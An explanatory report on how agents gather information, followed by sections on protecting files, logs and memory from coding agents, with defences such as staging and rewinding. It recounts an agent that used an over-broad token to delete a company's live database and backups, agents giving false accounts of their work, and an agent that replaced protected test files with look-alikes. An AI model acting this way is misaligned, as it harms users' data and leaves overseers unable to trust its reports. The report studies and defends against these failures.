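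The theorem also depends on which theory of rational choice it assumes. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) discusses how the result changes for agents that weigh risks differently from how expected utility theory prescribes, or whose beliefs are imprecise probabilities.

### Dual control

Looking and acting have been separate steps so far, but in the systems that the control theorist Alexander Feldbaum studied in 1960 and 1961, one action has to do both. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) credits Feldbaum with the term "dual control" and explains why the two aims conflict. When a controller disturbs a system more, it usually learns more about the system but controls it less well.

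Imagine a boat one metre off course whose rudder may be wired normally or backwards, with equal probability. A correction of u metres moves the boat that far in the intended direction or the opposite one. If the cost at each step is the squared distance from the course, the expected cost of the first step is

½(1 − u)² + ½(1 + u)² = 1 + u²

A controller that considers only the current step leaves the rudder alone. It learns nothing, does nothing at the next step for the same reason, and incurs a total loss of 2 over two steps. A dual controller might make a correction of 0.1 metres. This raises the expected loss of the first step to 1.01 but reveals the wiring, so the second correction can reduce the loss to zero. In a strong wind, such a small correction would reveal little, and the controller would need a larger one, which would raise the first step's expected loss further.

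*An Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach for Dual Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2019) explains that stochastic dynamic programming gives the exact balance. This method plans for every possible future observation and for how each would change the agent's beliefs and later actions. With ten possible actions and ten observations per step, a ten-step plan has 10²⁰ branches. Continuous quantities can take infinitely many values, and the formulas for the beliefs usually grow more complicated at each step.

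Engineers therefore use approximations, which *An explicit dual control approach for constrained reference tracking* (2022) divides into two groups. Implicit methods simplify the dynamic programming. The 2019 method, for example, plans for learning only in the first few steps, using a sample of possible systems and disturbances. After those steps, it assumes that the controller will only use information it already has. Explicit methods add probing directly to the controller's objective.

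Another option is to separate looking from acting again. In *Look Before You Act* (2026), a robot first moves its camera along a path chosen to suit its instructions, then handles objects using the new images. This makes planning simpler, but it works only if looking can reveal what the agent needs to know, and no camera angle would show how the boat's rudder responds.

### Robots and models that choose their views

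Sakamoto and colleagues tested their camera agent on 377 questions in 21 unfamiliar rooms, and another model graded the answers from 1 to 5. The trained agent averaged 3.05, compared with 2.81 for GPT-5.1 and 2.14 for the same model without the extra training. On a real robot arm, with 30 trials per method, the trained agent averaged 3.0, compared with 2.6 for GPT-5.1 and 1.4 for the model without the extra training.

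The agent averaged only 2.80 when it learned from situations along the shortest path to a good view. It did better with situations from an actual search, which is closer to what it would do in use. It sometimes found a good view and then moved on. Answering from the best-rated view it had visited, instead of the last one, would have raised the average to 3.16.

In *Toward Ambulatory Vision*, Koo, Choi and colleagues (2025) used a different reward. Their model chooses a turn, a distance and a second turn, and earns a reward if a second model answers the question correctly from the new view. The training questions all had yes-or-no answers, so the second model could guess correctly even from a useless view. Rating how well a view would support an answer avoids this problem, but it depends on reliable ratings. Sakamoto and colleagues found that their ratings were higher in successful searches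 than in failed ones about 82% of the time.

*VABench* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured what models gain from controlling their own view. The models operated simulated robot arms in 14 kinds of task. In one version, a model saw one image at a time and could use some of its limited actions to move the camera. In the other, it received five fixed views at every step instead.

| Model | Success with camera control | Success with five fixed views |
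|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-max | 57.5% | 27.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 56.1% | 33.9% |
| Opus-5 | 54.3% | 30.4% |
| Doubao-2.1 | 15.0% | 5.4% |

Qwen3.8-max placed a cube in a bowl 85% of the time with camera control and 5% without it. Success on grasping tasks fell much less, because the fixed views already covered the object. Each figure comes from a single run of 280 episodes. The cause of the gap is uncertain, because the models without camera control lacked the most useful views but may also have had trouble combining five images.

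Choosing where to look can help even if the camera stays still. *EyeRobot 2.0* (Hari, Kerr and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot with one fixed stereo camera and software that centres the images on a chosen point and keeps the most detail there. Part of the software learns which object to look at, and is rewarded when the resulting view helps predict a human demonstrator's movements. Across seven physical tasks, such as putting a straw in a cup, the robot succeeded about 67% of the time, compared with 27% for a robot that did not choose a point. In tasks where held objects blocked the view from wrist cameras, the robot succeeded 48% of the time without such cameras, compared with 22% for a robot that used them.

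Some models do poorly at inspecting even a single picture. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 85 puzzles that people solve by looking back over an image, such as following a rope through a tangle. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%. Agents that could write and run image-analysis code solved 24.7% to 50.6%.

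Newer models may do better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a test in which agents must discover how an environment works by acting in it, and 99.9% with a setup that preserved its reasoning between requests. The test requires agents to gather information actively, but not to inspect photographs closely.

### Looking only for confirmation

An agent may test a belief often and learn little if the tests would give the same results when the belief is false. Suppose the salad-making robot thinks an object is a knife and looks for a shiny edge. If 95% of knives and 90% of spoons have one, looking provides only 0.007 bits of information, even when the object is equally likely to be a knife or a spoon. That is about a fortieth of the information from one look at the doors.

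*An Exam for Active Observers* describes a case where an agent's code mistook a shadowed hedge in a maze for a path. The agent accepted the resulting route, although looking at the route drawn over the picture would have shown that it was wrong. In picture-comparison tasks, the models missed 73% to 100% of the real differences, apparently because they answered "same" by default.

An agent should be suspicious of a long series of confirmations if none of the checks had much chance of failing. Before each look, it should work out what its current explanation and the best rival predict, then choose the view where those predictions differ most. The robot could look at the object's tip, for example.

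### Curiosity and random noise

Some agents receive a reward for observations they fail to predict, which encourages them to visit unfamiliar places. Random noise never becomes predictable, so it can keep attracting such an agent. Burda and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested this by putting a television in a virtual maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The television drastically slowed learning, although with enough training the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently. Burda and colleagues note that a poor model can cause the same problem in a world that is not random.

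Surprise is a poor measure of learning here. The next flip of a fair coin always carries 1 bit of surprise. But if an agent started with no idea of the coin's bias and has seen 500 heads and 500 tails, the next flip gives it only about 0.0007 bits of information about that bias.

A trapped agent keeps returning to the same place while its prediction errors there stay high. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the first solution to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 1991 proposed rewarding the agent when its prediction errors shrink over time. Another is to estimate how much of the error is irreducible randomness and leave that part out of the reward. Rewarding rarely visited situations works in small grid worlds, but counting visits is impractical when almost every situation is new.

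### The dark room

An agent that tries to avoid surprise may have the opposite problem. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle describes living things as minimising surprise. Critics object that living things could best do this by staying in a dark room, where nothing happens. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith making this objection.

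Friston and colleagues reply in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) that surprise depends on the agent's model of the world:

surprise = −log₂ P(observation | model)

Suppose a model expects darkness 1% of the time and divides the rest equally among eight lit scenes. Darkness then carries 6.6 bits of surprise, and each lit scene about 3. An animal that expects food and light would therefore leave a dark room. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might stay, since it may expect to spend long periods in the dark.

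The reply answers the objection for creatures that evolved suitable expectations. Someone has to give an artificial agent such expectations, and they must also persist despite what the agent experiences. If the agent in the example revised its model after a month in the dark, darkness would stop surprising it.

One sign of this failure is that the agent's prediction errors fall while it visits fewer kinds of situation and gets less done. Designers can guard against it by specifying the outcomes they want separately from what the agent predicts, and by rewarding the agent for looking where it is likely to learn something relevant to those outcomes.

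### Measurements that change their object

Moving a camera changes what an agent sees but usually not the scene itself, while touching objects changes both. Bajcsy's 1989 report describes a robot that has to sort out a heap of objects. The robot often cannot tell by vision alone whether two touching parts are separate objects, so it pushes or pulls them. Each push changes the heap, and therefore the robot's next input, in ways the robot cannot fully predict.

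In the door example, suppose each look had a 10% chance of moving the prize to the other door afterwards. The agent should still choose the door the look indicated, but it would be right 74% of the time instead of 80%. The look would then be worth 0.24 instead of 0.3, before subtracting the penalty for looking. An agent that ignored the disturbance would overestimate both how often it would be right and the value of looking.

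Comparing measured cases with similar unmeasured ones can show whether measuring changed the results. A robot that pushes objects should get what it can from its camera before touching anything, and look again after each push. It should also mark earlier images as out of date, or it may later reach for an object where it was before the push.

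## Keeping files, logs and memory intact

If a robot overwrites an old camera image instead of marking it as out of date, nobody can check later what the heap looked like before the robot pushed it. A software agent can cause the same kind of loss by deleting a log or replacing a long file with a one-line note. New observations can correct many of an agent's mistakes. A bank, for example, can start lending to applicants it used to refuse and see whether they repay. But new observations can't recover the contents of a deleted file unless a copy exists.

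### How much a summary loses

Suppose a program has one of eight possible faults, all equally likely, and its log shows which one. Identifying the fault takes log₂(8) = 3 bits of information. An agent reads the log, records only whether one test passed, and deletes the log. A note with two possible values can hold at most 1 bit, so at least 2 of the 3 bits are lost.

The note holds a full bit only if the test fails for exactly four of the eight faults. If it fails for just one, the note holds 0.54 bits on average, and if it fails for all of them, the note holds none. Someone with only the note can name the right fault at most 25% of the time, while someone with the log can always name it.

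Further reasoning cannot improve on this. A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, covers any chain in which each item depends only on the one before it:

fault → log → note → conclusion

I(fault; conclusion) ≤ I(fault; note) ≤ I(fault; log)

Here I is the mutual information, the average number of bits one item provides about another. A more capable model may make better use of the note, but it cannot get more than 1 bit about the fault from it. General knowledge of programming doesn't raise this limit, because that knowledge is the same whichever fault occurred.

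The inequality applies only if the note is the sole remaining link to the fault. If another copy of the log exists, or if rerunning the program reproduces the fault, the agent can recover the missing information from the copy or the new run. Records of past events are therefore the hardest to replace. An agent can reopen a file to check its current contents, but it can't go back to observe an event such as a customer's order last March.

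Losing information doesn't always matter. An agent that only has to decide whether to release the program may need nothing beyond the test result. But an agent usually has to choose what to keep before it knows what it will need, and the losses build up when it summarises earlier summaries. If each summary keeps 90% of the details in the one before, only about 35% are left after ten summaries.

### What public reports show

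The 290 public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected date from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 are issues on the code-sharing site GitHub. The rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its labels.

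In 158 reports, an agent did confirmed harm, and another 49 reports demonstrated a way to attack an agent. The table covers these 207 reports, and each row leaves out unknown cases.

| | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| What the agent did | Wrote over or otherwise damaged files 44%, deleted them 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| How the agent reacted | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, recognised the harm and apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
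| When the user noticed | At once 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
| Whether the user could recover | Not fully 40%, with substantial effort 29%, easily 31% |

An agent that carries on as if nothing had happened will treat damaged files as sound and base further work on them. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory instead, because "~" stood for that directory in its command. Some false accounts included invented test results or steps for recovering the data.

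A more reliable model would not prevent all of these problems. Model errors contributed to 168 of the 290 reports, but failures of the harness, the program that runs the agent's tools, contributed to 218. For example, some harnesses blocked their own delete tool but let the agent delete the same files with a typed command.

These figures don't measure how often agents destroy data. Nobody knows how many sessions ended without harm, and a product may have more reports because it has more users. People are also more likely to report some losses than others. Suppose users report 1 in 100 of the losses they notice at once and 1 in 1,000 of the rest. If they noticed half of all losses at once, those would make up 91% of the reports. Someone who restores a file in a minute probably has little reason to write about it, so the true share of permanent losses may be well below 40%.

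*LemonHarness Technical Report* (Ren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis called SABER that also supports giving the most protection to actions that change something. Such actions made up only 14% to 18% of agents' steps, but a single wrong one reduced the odds of completing the task by 57% to 82%, compared with 7% to 15% for a wrong step that changed nothing. For a task with an 80% chance of success, the first kind of mistake would lower that chance to between 42% and 63%, and the second kind only to between 77% and 79%.

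### A deleted database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The AI Incident Database places the loss of its live database on 24 April 2026. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives the founder's account. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, and the loss happened in four steps:

1. While working on a routine task in a test version of the system, the agent ran into a mismatch in its login credentials.
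2. It searched for other credentials and found an access token for Railway, the company that hosted the data. Someone had created the token to manage web domains, but it allowed any operation.
3. The agent used the token to send Railway a request to delete a storage volume. Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, explains that the request was authenticated, so the system treated it like any other valid command.
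4. The volume held the live database. It also held the backups, so the same request deleted both. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

The latest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. Rental companies could no longer see who had booked which car, and an empty list of bookings looks the same whether nobody has booked or the records were deleted. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS started rebuilding its records by hand.

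The agent's mistake was to act on a guess as if it had checked. The published accounts do not describe it making a false report after the deletion. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken and acknowledged that it had guessed. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) quotes it as adding, "you never asked me to delete anything". The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted as it did, because a language model asked to explain itself writes new text based on its context, and that text may not match how it made the choice.

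Crane's early statement that three months of reservations were gone turned out to be wrong. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether recovery was possible. The Tom's Hardware article *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reproduces Crane's 27 April announcement that Railway had recovered the data. A copy must therefore have survived, although PocketOS couldn't reach it.

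### Six replaced test files

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller loss in an experiment. An agent running GPT-5.4 mini had to repair software that reads astronomical images in the FITS format, and to catalogue a set of images. Six of the FITS files were deliberately broken to test that the software rejected bad input, and the agent had to leave them unchanged.

The agent repaired the software but ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting. When the program could not read the six broken files, it overwrote them with valid images. The agent later made new broken files to replace the originals. The software rejected these too, so a test of the software's behaviour would have found nothing wrong. The automatic checker found the problem by comparing the contents of the new files with those of the originals.

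The agent had destroyed the evidence of exactly how each file was broken, and the replacements made it look as if the originals were still there. Knowing that the software rejected the originals was not enough to rebuild them, since it would reject countless other files too. Like the pass-or-fail note, that result preserved only a small part of the information. A future version of the software might wrongly accept one of the originals while still rejecting its replacement, and the testers would miss the bug.

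### When an agent's own notes are wrong

Agents that work on long tasks often keep notes so that they can discard old text. In *Don't Lose the Thread*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave agents one tool to record their plan and the facts they had verified, and another to clear the conversation and continue from only the original question and their notes.

This trade can improve accuracy. On a set of 103 research questions, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 60.2% correctly with its full history and 65.0% with the two tools. A small model with 8 billion parameters improved from 19.4% to 42.8% while reading about an eighth as much text, although nearly all of that improvement came from training it to use the tools. An agent that keeps its full history can also still miss its mistakes. In one run, such an agent settled on the wrong company at its fifth turn, then searched for more than thirty turns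 without going back to check.

The drawback appeared when the researchers altered the notes during runs that had otherwise succeeded. If they changed the plan just after the agent wrote it, the agent followed the false plan because it had not yet gathered any evidence that could contradict it. If they changed a fact mid-task, the agent often noticed, because the search results behind the fact were still in its context. The agent never recovered when they changed a fact it had recorded before clearing its context.

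Zhu and colleagues report these observations without rates, so their results don't show how often an agent would catch a false note. Their claim that the error is undetectable in principle after a reset is true of an agent that has only its notes. An agent that can search the web could look the fact up again, but it has no reason to, because a false note looks just like a true one.

A note can also become false without anyone altering it. Suppose an agent records that a branch, one of the parallel versions of a shared software project, is unprotected, meaning that the agent is allowed to overwrite its history. If the project's owners later protect the branch, an agent that relies on the old note may still try to overwrite other people's work.

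*StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such notes on 150 coding cases by changing one stored note and keeping everything else the same. The correct action was to carry out an operation in 125 cases and to stop safely in the other 25.

| State of the note | Correct and safe | Runs with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| Wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
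| Removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Wrong, with StateWise checking and repairing it | 93.3% | 0% |

Removing the wrong note made the agent much safer but hardly more successful, because it then lacked information it needed. The remedy is to replace the wrong value with the right one, which requires evidence from outside the notes.

### Logs outside the agent's reach

An append-only log accepts new entries but allows no changes to old ones. The harness, not the model, should write the log and store it under an account or on a machine that the agent cannot use. This also protects the log from an agent that deliberately deletes records, whether to hide what it has done or because its training rewarded it for altering its own evidence.

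Many programmers rely on Git, a version-control program, to recover old files. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git covers only the files a user has chosen to track. It also keeps their history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete along with everything else.

Backups need the same separation. If two copies each have a 1% chance of being lost in a given year, and the causes of loss are independent, the chance of losing both that year is 1 in 10,000. But if one command can delete both, as at PocketOS, the second copy gives no protection against that command.

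A log should record each command, its result and the files the command changed. A command that builds a program may also run a hidden script that deletes files. Ren and colleagues note that an agent usually sees only a tool's output and parts of its logs, while the real changes take place in the file system. A log copied from the agent's context would miss the same changes. The log should also show which entries the agent wrote.

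The log can include a checksum, a short number calculated from a file's contents, for each important file. If someone records the checksum before work starts, comparing it with a later one will almost certainly reveal any change, including a substitute file that behaves like the original. But a checksum can't be used to restore the file, because it contains too little information.

### Holding changes until someone approves them

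Staging means holding an agent's changes in a separate place until a person accepts them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that does this for every file the agent can reach. The agent sees its changes as though they had been applied, so it can continue working, but the original files stay as they were. At the end of the session, the user reviews the changes, and only the user can decide whether to apply them.

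YoloFS also saves a snapshot of the files after each command and gives the agent a list of what the command changed. If the agent sees damage, it can return to an earlier snapshot. Some older file systems discard everything after the restored snapshot, including the evidence of what went wrong. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes in an append-only journal, so the user can inspect them and the agent can restore them if going back was a mistake.

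The researchers tested this with 11 small projects in which an ordinary command did hidden damage. In one, a program meant to check code for errors deleted source files. Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, did the damage in 10 projects and asked the user before acting in the eleventh. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and undid it in 8 of the 11, although nobody had told it to look for any.

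In the remaining three, the agent mistook the damage for a normal part of the job. One script copied a project's source code to another folder and then deleted the original, which the agent thought was normal for a program that deploys software. The user could still have rejected these changes, because YoloFS had not yet applied them.

Eleven tasks are too few for a precise estimate, since a score of 8 out of 11 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 94%. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the lists of changes were short. In a speed test with the Linux source code, one session changed more than 100,000 files. No user could review that many one by one, and a user who accepted them all unread would lose the protection that staging gives.

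YoloFS slowed file reads and writes by no more than 2%, and applying the 100,000 changes took an extra 3.5 seconds. In 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, it interrupted the user 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9, because it no longer had to ask about changes the user could undo. The system works only on Linux.

Staging cannot undo what happens when an agent reads a secret, so YoloFS asks the user before an agent opens files in places the user has not yet approved. This might not have helped PocketOS. By default, YoloFS lets an agent read files inside its project without asking, so the agent could have read the Railway token if it was in one of them. The deletion took place on Railway's computers, which a file system on the user's machine does not control.

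The company that holds the data can delay deletions itself. Railway already delayed some deletions by 48 hours, but it carried out requests like the agent's immediately. After the incident, in the same week, it extended the delay to those requests. The delay only helps if someone notices the mistake within 48 hours.

### Returning to an earlier state

An agent that restores an earlier snapshot of its files may still have the later conversation in its context, describing changes that no longer exist. AgentRewind, built by Zhuang and colleagues, therefore restores the files and the conversation together. The agent chooses the point to return to and writes a short account of what went wrong. The system then returns both to that point, adds the account to the conversation, and lets the agent continue.

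In the FITS task, this let the agent return to just before it ran the catalogue program, with the six original files restored and its repairs to the software kept. Its account included a warning about the wrong setting, and it met all ten requirements on the next try. An agent that restarted from the beginning also recovered the original files each time, but it lost its repairs and never met all the requirements in 26 restarts.

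Zhuang and colleagues compared four approaches on 82 engineering tasks, with three runs of each.

| Approach | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart from the beginning, with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue, with a monitor blocking actions it judges unsafe | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

The advantage over restarting was clear for GPT-5.4, but for GPT-5.4 mini it could be due to chance. The monitor, which was meant to prevent damage, did GPT-5.4 more harm than good.

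Restoring the conversation but not the files left GPT-5.4 with a history that did not match its files, and its success rate was 43.9%, compared with 62.2% with no rewinding. In the earlier experiments, a cleaned-up history also did harm while the error was still in the database. The success rate was 65.9% when the files but not the conversation were restored, and 51.2% when the account of the failed attempt was left out.

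These tasks favoured rewinding because Zhuang and colleagues built them around engineering work that often includes steps the usual tools cannot reverse. An automatic checker also told the agent which requirement it had missed after each failed submission. Without a sign that it had done damage, an agent would have no reason to go back. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 command-line tasks, AgentRewind raised the success rate from 78.7% to 83.1%, a gain of four tasks.

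AgentRewind cannot reverse anything outside the agent's working folder, such as a message to another service or a change in a running program, so it could not have reversed the request to Railway. Even within the folder, it leaves files of secrets out of its snapshots, so it cannot restore a password file that the agent has overwritten. It also does not fully restore a project's Git history if that history is at the top level of the folder.

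The paper gives no figures for the extra computing time or text. Connecting AgentRewind to a new harness took 150 to 300 lines of code. The system has to save the state of the files after every model call and tool call. In the comparison runs without rewinding, models averaged from about 50 to 337 of these calls per task.

### Linking notes to their sources

An agent's notes may contain a wrong fact that it can no longer trace, and snapshots of files do not help with this. Zhu and colleagues propose, but have not tested, giving each fact in an agent's memory a pointer to the evidence behind it. The agent could then check the fact against its source after clearing its context.

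In the eight-fault example, the agent could write "test failed" and add the location of the saved log. The note would still be short, but anyone who opened the log could recover all 3 bits. A summary of a long conversation could likewise give the location of the full conversation, saved where the agent can read it but not change it.

A web page may change or disappear after an agent links to it, so the agent should save a dated copy of the passage it relied on. The copy proves what the page contained on that date, but the page may still have been wrong. An agent could also record a false claim and link it to a real page that does not support it, so anyone who checks the record later has to read the passage as well as confirm that the link works.

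Corrections should leave the old entry in place. StateWise marks a wrong value as replaced and keeps it together with the evidence for the new value. If the correction turns out to be a mistake, someone can find out what the note contained before and why it changed.

### Checking the real state before acting

A note from a good source can still be out of date, so an agent needs to check it against the current state before taking an action that is hard to reverse. The agent cannot check every note every time, so StateWise selects the ones that matter. It changes or removes one note at a time and asks the agent to plan again. The note matters if the planned action changes. In the branch example, removing the note might lead the agent to propose its changes for review instead of overwriting the branch.

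StateWise then looks for evidence about each of these notes. If a computer can observe the fact, such as whether a branch is protected, StateWise checks it with a read-only command. If the fact concerns what the developer wants, it asks the developer. It stores any correction, has the agent plan again, and checks the new plan before the agent acts. If it cannot settle an important note, it stops.

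Simply telling the agent to check for current information was much less effective. On a separate set of 150 cases with wrong notes, agents given that instruction made a check in 105 and finished 42.0% of the cases correctly and safely, compared with 88.7% for StateWise. The instruction leaves the agent to decide what to check, and an agent that trusts a wrong note may check something other than that note.

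Asking a person to approve each action prevented every unsafe action in the main set of cases, but only 36.0% of cases ended correctly. Refusing a bad action doesn't supply the right information, and it leaves the wrong note in place for the next task. Peng and colleagues also gave agents four tasks in a row, clearing everything but the stored notes between tasks. Agents with a wrong note completed 1.0% of the last three tasks correctly. With StateWise, which had usually corrected the note during the first task, they completed 92.7% correctly.

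StateWise did better with a wrong note than the ordinary agent did with a correct one (93.3% against 80.7%), so part of its advantage probably comes from the extra planning and checking rather than from repairing the note. It took no unsafe actions in 150 cases, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2%.

The cases were simpler than much real work, since each had only one faulty note and simulated developers answered the system's questions. Engineers using StateWise also have to specify in advance which facts each kind of action depends on and how to check them. Every note it tests requires another round of planning, so an action that depends on ten notes may need ten extra rounds. That much checking would be wasteful before an agent reads a file but worthwhile before it deletes a storage volume.
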